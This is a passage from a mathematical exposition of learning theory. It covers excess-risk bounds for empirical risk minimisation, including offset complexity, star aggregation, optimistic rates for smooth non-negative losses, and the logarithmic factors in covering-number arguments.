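For other classes, Liang and colleagues bound the offset complexity using covering numbers N(ε). If ln N(ε) grows like ε^(−p), the rate is n^(−2/(2+p)) for p < 2 and n^(−1/p) for p > 2. Functions of bounded slope on an interval have p = 1, so their rate is n^(−2/3). At p = 2, the bound is of order (log n)/√n, with the same avoidable logarithm that Dudley's integral gives for linear predictors of bounded norm.

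With unbounded functions or noise, Liang and colleagues need an additional assumption to obtain high-probability bounds. On a convex class, P_n f² must be at least 3/4 of Pf² for all relevant f simultaneously. The small-ball condition is weaker because it guarantees only some constant fraction. The products σ_i ξ_i then replace the signs σ_i in the offset complexity, so the bound depends on the actual noise. For d features and noise variance v, this gives a rate of vd/n.

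### Classes that are not convex

The offset approach also covers classes for which the Bernstein condition fails. A learner that has to choose one predictor from a finite list of N bounded predictors can have an excess risk of order 1/√n, as in the example of two constants. Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator avoids this by first finding the ERM ĝ in the list, then minimising the empirical risk over all mixtures of ĝ with one other predictor from the list. In the example, the second step searches all constants between −1 and 1.

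Liang and colleagues prove that the star estimator satisfies the sample inequality above with the quadratic term on the right multiplied by 1/18. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) improves this factor to 1/9 with a different geometric argument. A path of at most three line segments connects h* to the estimator, and the convexity argument applies to each segment. At least one segment has a third or more of the path's total length, and squaring 1/3 gives 1/9.

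Vijaykumar also extends the method from squared loss to other curved losses by measuring how far the loss lies above its tangent lines. The extension covers the logarithmic loss −ln t, whose slope is unbounded near t = 0. The ratio of its second derivative to its squared slope is always 1, so the loss curves most where it is steepest. Vijaykumar uses this ratio to prove fast rates for a variant of the star estimator in logistic regression. With q bounded features and K classes, the excess risk is of order Kq/n times powers of logarithms of n, K and the norm bound B.

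For finite lists, Liang and colleagues' bound is of order ln(max(N, n))/n, whereas the optimal rate is (ln N)/n. With N = 10 and n = 10,000, the two logarithms are 9.2 and 2.3. The extra ln n arises because the proof covers all the mixtures that the second step could produce. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022) remove it in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* by treating these mixtures as combinations of only a few predictors from the list.

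The main result is a high-probability version of the offset bound, with the usual ln(1/δ) dependence. A bound on the expected excess risk is not enough, because the star estimator can leave the original class and do better than h*, which makes its excess risk negative. Markov's inequality then does not apply, and the average may be small only because negative values cancel large positive ones.

The theorem replaces the Bernstein condition with what Kanade and colleagues call the offset condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator ĥ has to satisfy

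L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*) ≤ −γ·P_n(ĥ − h*)² + ε(δ)

for some γ > 0 and a small error term ε(δ). The Bernstein condition restricts every predictor in the class, while the offset condition concerns only the one that the algorithm returns. The proof also subtracts γ·Pg² inside the supremum, in addition to the sample average of g². With both penalties in place, the variance of the supremum is at most proportional to its expectation, so the proof does not need Talagrand's inequality or an assumption about the variance of each loss difference. The resulting complexity is never larger in order than the classical fixed point, but the theorem still assumes bounded predictions and targets.

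### Constants that localisation leaves at their worst-case values

The classical theorem often gives the right power of n but multiplies it by constants that describe the whole class. In *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, Xu and Zeevi (2020) show that if the loss has slope at most D and second derivative at least a over the full range of predictions and targets, the classical bound on the excess risk is at least D²/a times the fixed point for the loss differences. For squared loss, D grows with the largest possible error, even if h* has small errors. For logistic loss, a shrinks as the range of predictions widens. The second derivative at a prediction t is e^t/(1 + e^t)², so 1/a is about 5 if predictions stay between −1 and 1, but about 22,000 if they range from −10 to 10.

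Xu and Zeevi trace the problem to the requirement that ψ be sub-root. Under squared loss, the fluctuation of the loss differences at squared distance r from h* has a noise term like √(Ar), where A depends on the gradient of the loss at h*, and a quadratic term like Cr. A sub-root function cannot grow as fast as r, so a sub-root bound has to replace Cr with a multiple of √r that is large enough at the largest radius in the class, which brings in the worst-case constants.

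Keeping the two terms separate avoids it. The critical radius then solves

μr = √(Ar) + Cr,

where μ is the curvature of the loss. Once n is large enough that C ≤ μ/2, we can move Cr to the left side, which leaves r ≤ 4A/μ². For d features and noise variance v, A is of order vd/n, and C is of order √(d/n) for well-behaved inputs. The quadratic part therefore decides how many examples the bound requires but does not appear in the rate. Without the sub-root property, Xu and Zeevi have to apply a union bound over slices of the class, which adds only a log log n term.

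They also recover Mendelson's results more directly. The small-ball condition implies that if we cap (h − h*)² at u²·P(h − h*)², the capped function still has a mean of at least qu²·P(h − h*)². Capped functions are bounded, so standard concentration inequalities apply to them, and a lower bound for the capped function also holds for the original. The same argument replaces the worst-case curvature of the loss with its curvature over errors of the size that h* typically makes. For logistic or Huber loss, the bound then depends on the noise around the best predictor rather than on the most extreme predictions in the class.

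## Any hypothesis class with a smooth, non-negative loss

For VC classes and kernels, the fixed point is small because the complexity of the class falls quickly close to h*. For linear predictors of bounded norm in very many dimensions, it may hardly fall at all, and then the same argument gives only a 1/√n rate. Srebro and colleagues localise through the loss function instead. If the loss is smooth and non-negative, it is nearly flat around the predictions of a low-risk predictor, so small changes to those predictions barely change the risk. This gives an optimistic rate for any class, using only its global Rademacher complexity.

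### The self-bounding lemma

Let f(t) be the loss as a function of the prediction t, with the label fixed. Suppose f is H-smooth and non-negative on the whole real line. Then

|f′(t)| ≤ √(4H·f(t)) for every t.

To prove this, move from t to another point r. By the mean value theorem, f(r) = f(t) + f′(s)(r − t) for some s between them. Smoothness means that f′(s) differs from f′(t) by at most H|r − t|, so

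0 ≤ f(r) ≤ f(t) + f′(t)(r − t) + H(r − t)².

The choice r = t − f′(t)/(2H) turns the right-hand side into f(t) − f′(t)²/(4H), and rearranging gives the lemma.

The point r lies downhill from t. A smooth, non-negative function can't have a very steep slope where its value is small, because smoothness limits how fast the slope changes and the function would fall below zero before the slope flattened. Integrating the slope instead of using its largest value improves the constant from 4 to 2, and the bound with constant 2 is exact for the squared loss. For example, when the squared loss is 0.01, its slope has magnitude 0.2, which equals the bound √(2·2·0.01).

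Both smoothness and non-negativity are necessary. The absolute loss has a kink at zero, and its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere else, however small the loss is. The function f(t) = t is smooth but negative for t < 0, and its slope is 1 even at t = 0, where its value is zero.

### A heuristic for the optimistic rate

The global bound contains the term 2D·R_n, where D is the largest slope of the loss. (In this section, R_n is the worst-case Rademacher complexity of the class.) Srebro and colleagues ask what would happen if only the slope at the learned predictor ĥ mattered. By the lemma and Jensen's inequality, the average size of that slope is at most √(4H·L(ĥ)). Using this value for D and leaving out the confidence term gives

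L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4√(H·L(ĥ))·R_n.

The risk again appears on both sides. If A ≤ B + C√A for non-negative numbers, then A ≤ B + C√B + C², and so

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4√(H·L*)·R_n + 16H·R_n².

With R_n = √(R/n), this is an optimistic rate. For squared loss with R = 1 and n = 10,000, the excess risk would be 0.0032 if L* = 0 and 0.0089 if L* = 0.01. The corresponding term in the global bound is 0.08 for either value of L*.

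This argument is not yet a proof because it bounds only the average slope, while the contraction lemma requires a bound on the slope at every training example. A predictor with average loss r could have all of its loss on one of the n examples. The loss there would be nr, so the bound on the slope would be √n times as large as for an example with loss r.

### The theorem

Srebro and colleagues close this gap with a lemma about the predictors whose empirical risk is at most r. The losses of these predictors form a class with worst-case Rademacher complexity at most

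ψ(r) = 21√(6Hr)·ln^1.5(64n)·R_n.

Apart from constants and logarithms, this bound is the one contraction would give with slope √(4Hr). Together, those constants and logarithms make it about 1,260 times larger at n = 10,000. The next section discusses the logarithm and the lemma's proof, which uses covering numbers.

The function ψ is a constant times √r, so it is sub-root, and squaring that constant gives its fixed point:

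r* = 2646·H·ln³(64n)·R_n².

In the earlier sections, finding r* required knowledge of the class near h*, such as its eigenvalues. Here the factor √r comes from the slope of the loss, so the global complexity is enough.

Suppose now that the losses lie between 0 and b. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + K·{ √L̂(h)·(√H·log^1.5 n·R_n + √(b·log(1/δ)/n)) + H·log³ n·R_n² + b·log(1/δ)/n },

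and ERM satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + K·{ √L*·(√H·log^1.5 n·R_n + √(b·log(1/δ)/n)) + H·log³ n·R_n² + b·log(1/δ)/n },

where K is a numerical constant below 10^5.

The proof inserts r* into a localisation bound from Olivier Bousquet's 2002 thesis. Leaving out the confidence terms, that bound is

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 45r* + √(8r*·L(h)).

Solving it as in the heuristic gives L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(8r*·L̂(h)) + 72r*. The bound for ERM then follows by passing from L̂(ĥ) to L*, as in the section on the localisation theorem.

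The range b does not appear in r*. It enters only through the inequalities of Talagrand and Bernstein, and there it always comes with log(1/δ)/n. Bousquet's bound also has a log log n next to log(1/δ), which the term in r* usually absorbs. Suppose predictions range over [−M, M], some predictor reaches M, and every label has a prediction in this range with zero loss. The slope at that prediction is also zero, so the loss cannot exceed 2HM² anywhere in the range. On a sample that repeats one input where the prediction is M, Khintchine's inequality gives R_n ≥ M/√(2n). Together these imply

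b/n ≤ 4H·R_n²,

so b·log log n/n is far below r*, and the confidence term b·log(1/δ)/n is at most 4·log(1/δ) times H·R_n².

*Smoothness, Low-Noise and Fast Rates* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, also takes b as a bound on the loss itself. The later version requires only that, for each label, the loss varies by at most b as the prediction changes. That condition is too weak, because a loss that depends only on the label would have b = 0 and H = 0, and the theorem would then imply zero sampling error.

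The theorem's constants are too large for it to give useful numerical estimates. For squared loss with R_n = 1/√n, the term 72r* stays above 1 until n reaches about 7 billion. The rates still hold for every class and distribution, and neither the class nor the loss has to be convex.

The theorem needs the worst-case complexity. Rina Foygel and Srebro studied matrix completion, which is predicting the missing entries of a matrix, with a limit on the sum of the matrix's singular values. When the observed entries are chosen uniformly at random, the expected Rademacher complexity of this class is well behaved, but learning with squared loss can fail. Srebro and colleagues suspect that the expected complexity would suffice for losses that are both smooth and Lipschitz.

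Allowing a small extra multiple of L* makes the rate fast, as the factor K/(K − 1) does in the localisation theorem. For instance, the bound on the risk approaches 1.01·L* at a rate of 1/n, up to logarithms. This guarantee is strong if the class contains a very good predictor, but if L* = 0.25, it allows an excess risk of 0.0025 however large n is.

### What each assumption contributes

Srebro and colleagues combine the theorem with earlier results in a table of rates. A parametric class has finite dimension d and predictions of size at most 1. Linear predictors with d features, for example, have dimension d. A scale-sensitive class may have infinite dimension but satisfies R_n ≤ √(R/n). The table omits constants and logarithms. The numbers in brackets are for n = 10,000, L* = 0.01, d = 10 and R = D = H = λ = 1.

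| Loss | Parametric class | Scale-sensitive class |
|---|---|---|
| D-Lipschitz | dD/n + √(dD·L*/n) (0.0042) | √(D²R/n) (0.01) |
| H-smooth | dH/n + √(dH·L*/n) (0.0042) | HR/n + √(HR·L*/n) (0.0011) |
| H-smooth and λ-strongly convex | (H/λ)·dH/n (0.001) | HR/n + √(HR·L*/n) (0.0011) |

Smoothness improves the rate only in the right-hand column. For a parametric class, a Lipschitz loss is enough for an optimistic rate because the class already shrinks quickly near h*. Strong convexity helps only in the left-hand column, where it removes the term with L*. Three examples show that the remaining 1/√n terms are unavoidable.

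**Absolute loss without noise.** This is the example from the first section, with 2n perpendicular inputs and a hidden sign for each. The paper uses larger labels, ±1/√n, and its w* adds up only n of the 2n directions, which keeps its length at 1 but makes it wrong on the other n inputs. A predictor that is right on all 2n inputs has length √2 and lies outside the class. With the smaller labels in the first section, such a predictor fits in the class, and the order of the bound stays the same.

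Rounding off the kink does not help. Replace the absolute loss by a quadratic for errors below some width g, which gives H = 1/g and changes the loss by at most g/2. If L* = 0, the smooth rate for the new loss is R/(gn), constants and logarithms aside, and the total error is

R/(gn) + g/2.

The best choice is g = √(2R/n), which makes the total √(2R/n). A narrower quadratic stays closer to the absolute loss, but its curvature is too high for smoothness to help.

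**Squared loss with noise in high dimension.** The input is one of d = √n/σ perpendicular unit vectors, each equally likely. The label of the i-th vector is r_i/(2√d) plus normal noise of variance σ², where r_i is an unknown sign (±1). The best predictor w* has length 1/2, and L* = σ². Since the vectors are perpendicular, the excess risk of w is ‖w − w*‖²/d.

With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, there are 1,000 vectors, and each appears about 10 times. The hidden means are ±0.016, while the average of ten labels has a standard error of 0.032. This ratio of one half is the same for every n and σ. Any guess at a sign is therefore wrong at least 31% of the time on average, and so every learner has an expected excess risk of at least

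0.31/(4d) = 0.077·√(L*/n).

The bound is larger for ERM over weight vectors of length at most 1. The vector of errors in the d averages has squared length of about 1, so the unconstrained minimiser typically lies outside the unit ball. ERM then returns a vector of length 1, which is at least 1/2 away from w*, and its excess risk is at least √(L*/n)/4.

Squared loss on a convex parametric class has a fast rate. This example is consistent with that because the dimension d grows like √n, so the problem gets harder as n increases. If d stayed at 1,000, the excess risk would eventually fall like dσ²/n.

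This one-dimensional example has a loss that is smooth but not strongly convex. Let x = 1 with probability q and x = 0 otherwise. When x = 0, the label y is 0. When x = 1, y is +1 with probability p = 1/2 + 0.2/√(qn) and −1 otherwise. The predictors are t = wx with w between −1 and 1. The loss is (t − y)² when |t − y| ≤ 1/2 and |t − y| − 1/4 otherwise, which makes it 2-smooth.

For w between −1/2 and 1/2, both possible labels at x = 1 give an error above 1/2, so both losses are on their straight parts. The risk is

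q·(3/4 − (2p − 1)w),

which is almost flat. Its minimum lies just above w = 1/2. If the sample happens to contain more labels of −1 than of +1, however, ERM chooses some w ≤ −1/2. There are about qn labels at x = 1, and for large qn the negative ones outnumber the positive ones about a third of the time. The excess risk is then at least

q(2p − 1) = 0.4·√(q/n).

The risk at w = 0 is 3q/4, so L* is at most 3q/4 and the excess risk is at least 0.46·√(L*/n). With n = 10,000 and q = 0.04, L* is about 0.03 and the excess risk is at least 0.0008. Under squared loss, ERM would return the average label at x = 1, with an expected excess risk of about 1/n, or 0.0001. Because the squared loss is curved everywhere, ERM predicts a value near zero when the labels are split almost evenly, instead of choosing between two distant values.

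### Norm and dimension in one problem

A linear class in d dimensions with bounded norm belongs to both columns of the table, so both rates apply. Srebro and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with average squared length B², a true weight vector of length 1 and normal noise of variance σ². The method is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. With the best penalty, the expected excess risk is at most of order

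min( B², B²/n + Bσ/√n, dσ²/n ).

The middle term is an optimistic rate with R = B² and L* = σ². A separate theorem about penalised minimisers gives this term without logarithms. The last term is the classical rate for least squares, which doesn't depend on the length of the inputs or of w. *On the Interaction between Norm and Dimensionality* (Liang and Srebro, 2010) shows that when there is no penalty, its exact value is dσ²/(n − d − 1). The covariance of the inputs cancels because inputs with more variation make the weights easier to estimate but also make errors in the weights increase the loss more.

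Take B² = 100, σ² = 0.01 and d = 100,000.

| n | B²/n | Bσ/√n | dσ²/n | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.01 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The bound first falls like B²/n. At n = B²/σ² = 10,000, the excess risk is down to about the level of the noise, after which the bound falls more slowly, like Bσ/√n. The dimension doesn't affect the bound until n = d²σ²/B² = 1,000,000, when the rate becomes fast again and the bound falls like dσ²/n. Srebro and colleagues also list an initial regime in which the risk stays at B². In the formula, B²/n is below B² almost immediately, so any flat stretch comes from the omitted constant, which is in the hundreds.

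This is an upper bound, and the actual learning curve depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all 100,000 directions, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of only B²/d = 0.001, so the first two stages disappear.

Liang and Srebro analysed a case in which several stages do occur for a single distribution. The signal lies along one direction, in which the inputs have variance B², and the other directions are irrelevant and have total variance C². Their estimator fits each coordinate separately. In a limit where the problem grows with n, its excess risk with the best penalty is within a factor of four of

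min( B², 2C²σ/(B√(dn)), dσ²/n ).

For B² = 1, C² = 10, d = 100 and σ² = 100, the curve is roughly flat until n = 400, falls like 1/√n until n = 250,000, and falls like 1/n after that. For full ridge regression, a fourth stage was only a conjecture, based on a bound for stochastic gradient descent.

The clean rate dσ²/n also relies on the Gaussian model. Shamir (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, assumed only that inputs have length at most 1 and labels lie between −Y and Y. Here B is the limit on the length of the weight vector. If B ≥ 2Y, any algorithm that returns a linear predictor has, on some distribution, an expected excess risk of at least a constant times

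min( Y², (B² + dY²)/n, BY/√n ).

The term B²/n remains even when d = 1. Let Y = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000, and suppose the label is always 1. Under the first distribution, x is 0.1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the best weight is 10. The second distribution is the same except that x equals 1 with probability 1/30,000. A weight of 10 would predict 10 instead of 1 on that input, so the best weight falls to 7.7. About 72% of samples from the second distribution do not contain this input and so cannot be distinguished from samples from the first. The weight 10 has an excess risk of 0.0007 under the second distribution, and the weight 7.7 has an excess risk of 0.0005 under the first, while dY²/n is only 0.0001.

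Shamir conjectured that ERM matches this lower bound up to logarithms. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020) disproved this in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*. They set Y = 1 and B of order √d, which makes Shamir's bound of order d/n when n is large. They then constructed a distribution on which ERM's excess risk is at least of order d^1.5/n. Most inputs are dense vectors, but a few are sparse and strongly influence the fit, and ERM overfits those. A non-linear predictor, a modified Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster from online learning, achieves dY²/n for every distribution of inputs.

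The class in this example is convex and bounded, so the Bernstein condition holds and ERM has a 1/n rate. The problem is the factor multiplying 1/n, which classical localisation bounds by order d² because the contraction lemma uses the largest possible slope of the loss. For d = 100, the orders are 100/n for the non-linear predictor, 1,000/n for the lower bound on ERM and 10,000/n for the classical upper bound.

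### Error-bound conditions

In a parametric class, curvature of the risk can make ERM converge even faster than 1/n when L* is small. Zhang, Yang and Jin (2017) prove this in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* by comparing gradients instead of losses. They assume the loss is a convex, non-negative function of a weight vector w in d dimensions, whose gradient changes at most H times as fast as w. The self-bounding lemma still holds, with the length of the gradient in place of the slope.

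Since ŵ minimises L̂ over a convex set, moving from ŵ towards w* cannot reduce L̂ at first. Combining this with the convexity of L gives

L(ŵ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(ŵ) − ∇L̂(ŵ)‖·‖ŵ − w*‖.

The gradient error at ŵ is at most the gradient error at w* plus the change in that error between the two points. The gradient error at w* concerns an average of n independent gradients, whose mean squared length is at most 4H·L*, so it is typically at most √(4H·L*/n). Suppose that the risk L is λ-strongly convex. Once n exceeds a constant times κ·d·log n, where κ = H/λ is the condition number, the change in the error is small enough to ignore. Strong convexity also gives ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ √(2E/λ), where E is the excess risk. Hence

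E ≤ √(4H·L*/n)·√(2E/λ), and so E ≤ 8κ·L*/n.

The high-probability bound by Zhang and colleagues has an additional term of order 1/(λn²). With n = 100,000, κ = 10, λ = 1 and L* = 0.001, the two terms are 10^−7 and 10^−10, ignoring constants. For comparison, d/n is 0.001 when d = 100.

This is consistent with the rate dσ²/n for least squares. When the inputs have a fixed length and vary equally in all directions, κ equals d, so κ·L*/n is dσ²/n. If L* = 0, every gradient at w* is zero by the self-bounding lemma. Both terms then vanish, and the rest of the bound is exponentially small in n/(κd).

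The sample-size requirement κ·d·log n depends on the dimension d, but for losses that depend on w only through a linear prediction, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a requirement of order κ². *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) obtains a similar dimension-free result for general smooth, strongly convex and non-negative losses by measuring how much the gradients at the ERM solution change when one training example changes.

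Without strong convexity, Zhang and colleagues prove a rate of d·log n/n + √(L*/n). Srebro and colleagues' bound for linear predictors does not depend on d. For general convex losses, however, Vitaly Feldman showed that ERM cannot avoid a linear dependence on d, even when the losses are smooth. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) strengthens the negative results for ERM, but its lower bounds do not yet apply to smooth losses.

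Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Rates of ERM and Stochastic Approximation*, replace strong convexity with an error-bound condition:

‖w − w*‖² ≤ α·(L(w) − L*)^θ for every w,

where w* is the minimiser of the risk closest to w, α is a constant and θ lies between 0 and 1. Strong convexity is a special case with θ = 1. Unlike the Bernstein condition, this one allows many minimisers, since each w has its own w*.

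If the loss is G-Lipschitz in w, the square of the difference in loss between w and w* is at most G²‖w − w*‖². Its mean is then at most G²α times the θ-th power of the excess risk, which is the weaker variance condition from the section on the localisation theorem. Under this condition, ERM has rate (d·log n/n)^(1/(2−θ)).

For smooth, non-negative convex losses, repeating the gradient argument with the new condition gives a term (αH·L*/n)^(1/(2−θ)). Liu and colleagues' full bound, without constants and confidence terms, is

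d·log n/n + (d·log n·L*/n)^(1/(2−θ)).

With n = 1,000,000, d = 10, L* = 0.001 and θ = 1/2, the Lipschitz rate is 0.00046 and the smooth rate is 0.000015, ignoring logarithms. For larger n, the first term improves to (d·log n/n)^(2/(2−θ)). If θ = 1 and L* is of order d·log n/n or less, the excess risk is then of order (d·log n/n)².

The condition also gives fast rates for some losses that are neither smooth nor strongly convex. Consider the hinge loss with predictions between −1 and 1. It equals 1 − y⟨w, x⟩ throughout this range, so the risk is a linear function of w with slope −μ, where μ = E[yx]. On the ball of weight vectors of length at most B, the minimiser points along μ, and a short calculation shows that

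‖w − w*‖² ≤ (2B/‖μ‖)·(L(w) − L*).

So θ = 1, and ERM has a rate of d·log n/n. However, the constant α = 2B/‖μ‖ grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The fast rate therefore holds for each fixed distribution with μ ≠ 0, but the sample size needed for it to appear can be arbitrarily large, as with the two constant classifiers whose risks are nearly equal.

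## Where the log³ n in the smooth-loss bound comes from, and what removes it

The log³ n in the bound for smooth losses comes from a single lemma. For the predictors with empirical risk at most r, it bounds the worst-case Rademacher complexity of their losses by

21√(6Hr)·ln^1.5(64n)·R_n.

The fixed point is the square of the factor in front of √r, so log^1.5 becomes log³. The lemma doesn't follow from contraction, because a small average loss does not limit the slope of the loss at every example. Srebro and colleagues instead convert Rademacher complexity into covering numbers, use smoothness there, and convert back.

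### From predictions to losses

Let f(t) again be the loss at prediction t, with the label fixed. If f is H-smooth and non-negative, then for any two predictions t and s

(f(t) − f(s))² ≤ 6H·(f(t) + f(s))·(t − s)².

Srebro and colleagues prove this by treating small and large steps separately. A shorter argument uses the square root of the loss. The sharper form of the self-bounding lemma gives |f′| ≤ √(2Hf), so the slope of √f, which is f′/(2√f), is at most √(H/2) in absolute value. (Adding a small constant to f and letting it tend to zero handles points where f is zero.) Hence √f(t) and √f(s) differ by at most √(H/2)·|t − s|. Squaring f(t) − f(s) = (√f(t) − √f(s))(√f(t) + √f(s)) and bounding the square of the second factor by 2(f(t) + f(s)) gives the inequality with H in place of 6H.

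Now take two predictors h and g, both with empirical risk at most r, and average the inequality over the training examples. The losses of h and g add up to at most 2r on average, so the root-mean-square difference between the losses is at most

√(12Hr)·max_i |h(x_i) − g(x_i)|.

Therefore, if a set of predictors covers the class to within ε at every training example, their losses cover the loss class to within √(12Hr)·ε in root mean square. Each predictor in the cover must have empirical risk at most r. We can ensure this by replacing each one with a nearby predictor that does, which doubles ε. For squared loss and r = 0.01, the sharper constant shows that if two predictors agree to within 0.01 on every example, their losses differ by at most 0.002 in root mean square.

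The difference is largest here because the loss may be concentrated on one example. Suppose h has loss nr on one example and zero on all others, and g differs from h only on that example, by a small amount u. The predictions then differ by u/√n in root mean square. Under squared loss, the slope at that example is 2√(nr), so the losses differ by about 2√r·u in root mean square. This is √n times larger than the same slope bound would give if the difference in predictions were spread evenly across the examples. A cover in mean-square distance would not account for this.

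### Fat-shattering dimension

Srebro and colleagues bound the number of predictors in such a cover using the fat-shattering dimension, a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions. A class shatters a set of points at scale ε if there is a level s_i for each point such that, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some function in the class is at least ε/2 above s_i at every plus point and at least ε/2 below s_i at every minus point. The fat-shattering dimension fat(ε) is the size of the largest set the class shatters at scale ε.

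Take linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most B, and d perpendicular inputs of length X. To put the prediction ε/2 above or below zero on each input, the weight vector needs d components of size ε/(2X), so its length is √d·ε/(2X). This is at most B when d ≤ 4B²X²/ε². With B = X = 1, the class shatters 400 points at scale 0.1 and 40,000 at scale 0.01.

A class that shatters many points can match random signs well, so a small Rademacher complexity forces a small fat-shattering dimension. Suppose the class shatters d points at scale ε, and that d divides n. Build a sample by repeating each point n/d times. The random signs at point i add up to some number S_i, whose expected size is at least √(n/(2d)) by Khintchine's inequality. Choose one function that lies above the levels where S_i is positive and below them elsewhere, and a second function that does the opposite. Their difference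 has the sign of S_i at each point and size at least ε, so one of the two matches the signs with a total of at least half of ε·Σ_i |S_i|. Dividing by n and averaging gives

R_n ≥ (ε/2)·√(d/(2n)), or d ≤ 8n·R_n²/ε².

If d does not divide n, rounding up the number of repetitions at most doubles this. Srebro and colleagues state the bound as 4n·R_n²/ε² because they use a distance of ε, not ε/2, on each side of the levels. For ε above 2R_n, the dimension is below n, and the proof needs only these scales.

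### Adding up the scales

The last ingredient is a bound on the maximum-distance cover. If the predictions lie between −B and B, Srebro and colleagues use

ln N(ε) ≤ fat(ε)·ln(2eBn/(ε·fat(ε))).

Since fat(ε) is at most a constant times n·R_n²/ε², the integrand √(ln N(ε)/n) in Dudley's integral is of order R_n/ε times the square root of a logarithm. Splitting that logarithm into ln(2eB/ε) and ln(n/fat(ε)) gives two integrals of similar size. The first is

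R_n ∫ √(ln(2eB/ε)) dε/ε = (2/3)·R_n·[ln^1.5(2eB/R_n) − ln^1.5(2e)],

with ε running from R_n to B. Without the square root, the integral would be R_n·ln(B/R_n). Every halving of ε would then contribute the same amount, because the logarithm of the number of functions grows fourfold while the functions themselves become half as large. About seven halvings lead from B to R_n when n = 10,000 and R_n = B/√n.

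Srebro and colleagues express the result in terms of n by using the inequality R_n ≥ B/√(2n) from the previous section, which implies that 2eB/R_n is at most 8√n.

| Step of the proof | Factor in ψ(r) | Factor in r* |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the predictions at every example | log^0.5 n | log n |
| Adding up the scales | log n | log² n |
| Both | log^1.5 n | log³ n |

Mean-square covers need fewer elements. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) summarises the known bounds, and the one for mean-square distance contains ln(2/ε) but no n. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*, show that even this logarithm disappears if the dimension at least halves whenever ε grows by some fixed factor. Classes with fat(ε) of order 1/ε² satisfy that condition. If mean-square covers of the predictions were enough for the lemma, r* would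 therefore contain log² n instead of log³ n.

The remaining log² n is harder to remove by this route. Some classes have a fat-shattering dimension of order 1/ε² but a complexity that exceeds the corresponding 1/√n by a factor of log n. The proof of the lemma retains only the fat-shattering dimension of the predictors, which can be of the same order for such a class as for one whose complexity is of order 1/√n.

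### A gap in the covering bound

The maximum-distance bound above does not follow from Srebro and colleagues' proof. They round the predictions to a grid of levels 0, 1, …, k and count the resulting functions, much as one counts the labellings of a VC class. If the grid functions have fat-shattering dimension d at scale 2, then Σ_{i≤d} C(n, i)·k^i functions cover the class on n points to within 1/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n points.

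A result about partial classifiers contradicts this count. A partial classifier labels some points 0 or 1 and leaves the rest undefined. A completion of a class of partial classifiers is a set of ordinary classifiers that includes, for each partial one, a classifier that agrees with it wherever it is defined. In *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes*, Cheung, Hatami and colleagues (2023) cite a theorem of Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran that, for some constant c > 0, there are partial classes of VC dimension 1 on n points whose every completion has at least n^(c·log n) members.

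The labels 0, undefined and 1 can be read as the grid levels 0, 1 and 2. Shattering at scale 2 requires the values 0 and 2, so the dimension is 1, and the count would allow a cover of only 1 + 2n functions. Rounding each function's values to the nearer of 0 and 2 would turn this cover into a completion of the partial class, but for large n, 1 + 2n functions are too few for that. Cheung and colleagues explain that a polynomial count does hold when the partial class has bounded Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension in online learning.

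The example refutes the counting step but not the covering bound, which compares slightly different scales. Noga Alon and colleagues had proved a version with ln² n for a fixed scale and dimension. Rudelson and Vershynin lowered the ln² n to ln^(1+a) n for any a > 0 and conjectured that a single logarithm is enough. If their bound replaces the one Srebro and colleagues use, ψ(r) contains log^(1.5+a/2) n and r* contains log^(3+a) n, with constants that depend on a.

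For linear predictors, a direct argument gives a single logarithm. Fix n inputs of length at most X and a weight vector w of length at most B, and start from v = 0. Whenever the predictions of w and v differ by more than ε on some input x_i, add or subtract (ε/X²)·x_i to bring v's prediction closer. Each step lowers ‖w − v‖² by at least ε²/X², and this quantity starts at no more than B², so the procedure stops after at most R/ε² steps, where R = B²X². Each step is one of 2n choices, so the procedure can end at no more than (2n + 1)^(R/ε²) different vectors. Hence

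ln N(ε) ≤ (R/ε²)·ln(2n + 1),

and for this class the log³ n holds as stated, apart from constants.

### ERM needs at least one logarithm

The log³ n factor is larger than necessary in many problems, but a bound that holds for every ERM must keep some logarithmic factor. The example of a class where ERM can miss a point also works for linear predictors with squared loss. Suppose the inputs are N = 2n/ln n perpendicular unit vectors, each equally likely and labelled 0. The class contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, so R_n ≤ 1/√n and L* = 0.

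As before, the sample almost certainly misses some of the N vectors. If ERM returns one of the missing vectors as its weight vector, it makes no error on the sample but predicts 1 instead of 0 on that vector. Its risk is again ln n/(2n), whereas R_n² is at most 1/n. The term H·log³ n·R_n² in the theorem therefore needs a factor of at least order log n, even though the class and the loss are convex. For general classes, a gap of log² n remains between this log n and the proved log³ n.

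The same vectors show why the size of a maximum-distance cover depends on the number of examples. On n distinct inputs, consider the n predictors that equal 1 on one input and 0 on the rest. Any two of them differ by 1 on some input, so covering them all to within less than 1/2 takes n functions. In mean-square distance, however, each lies within 1/√n of the zero function.

### The constants in numbers

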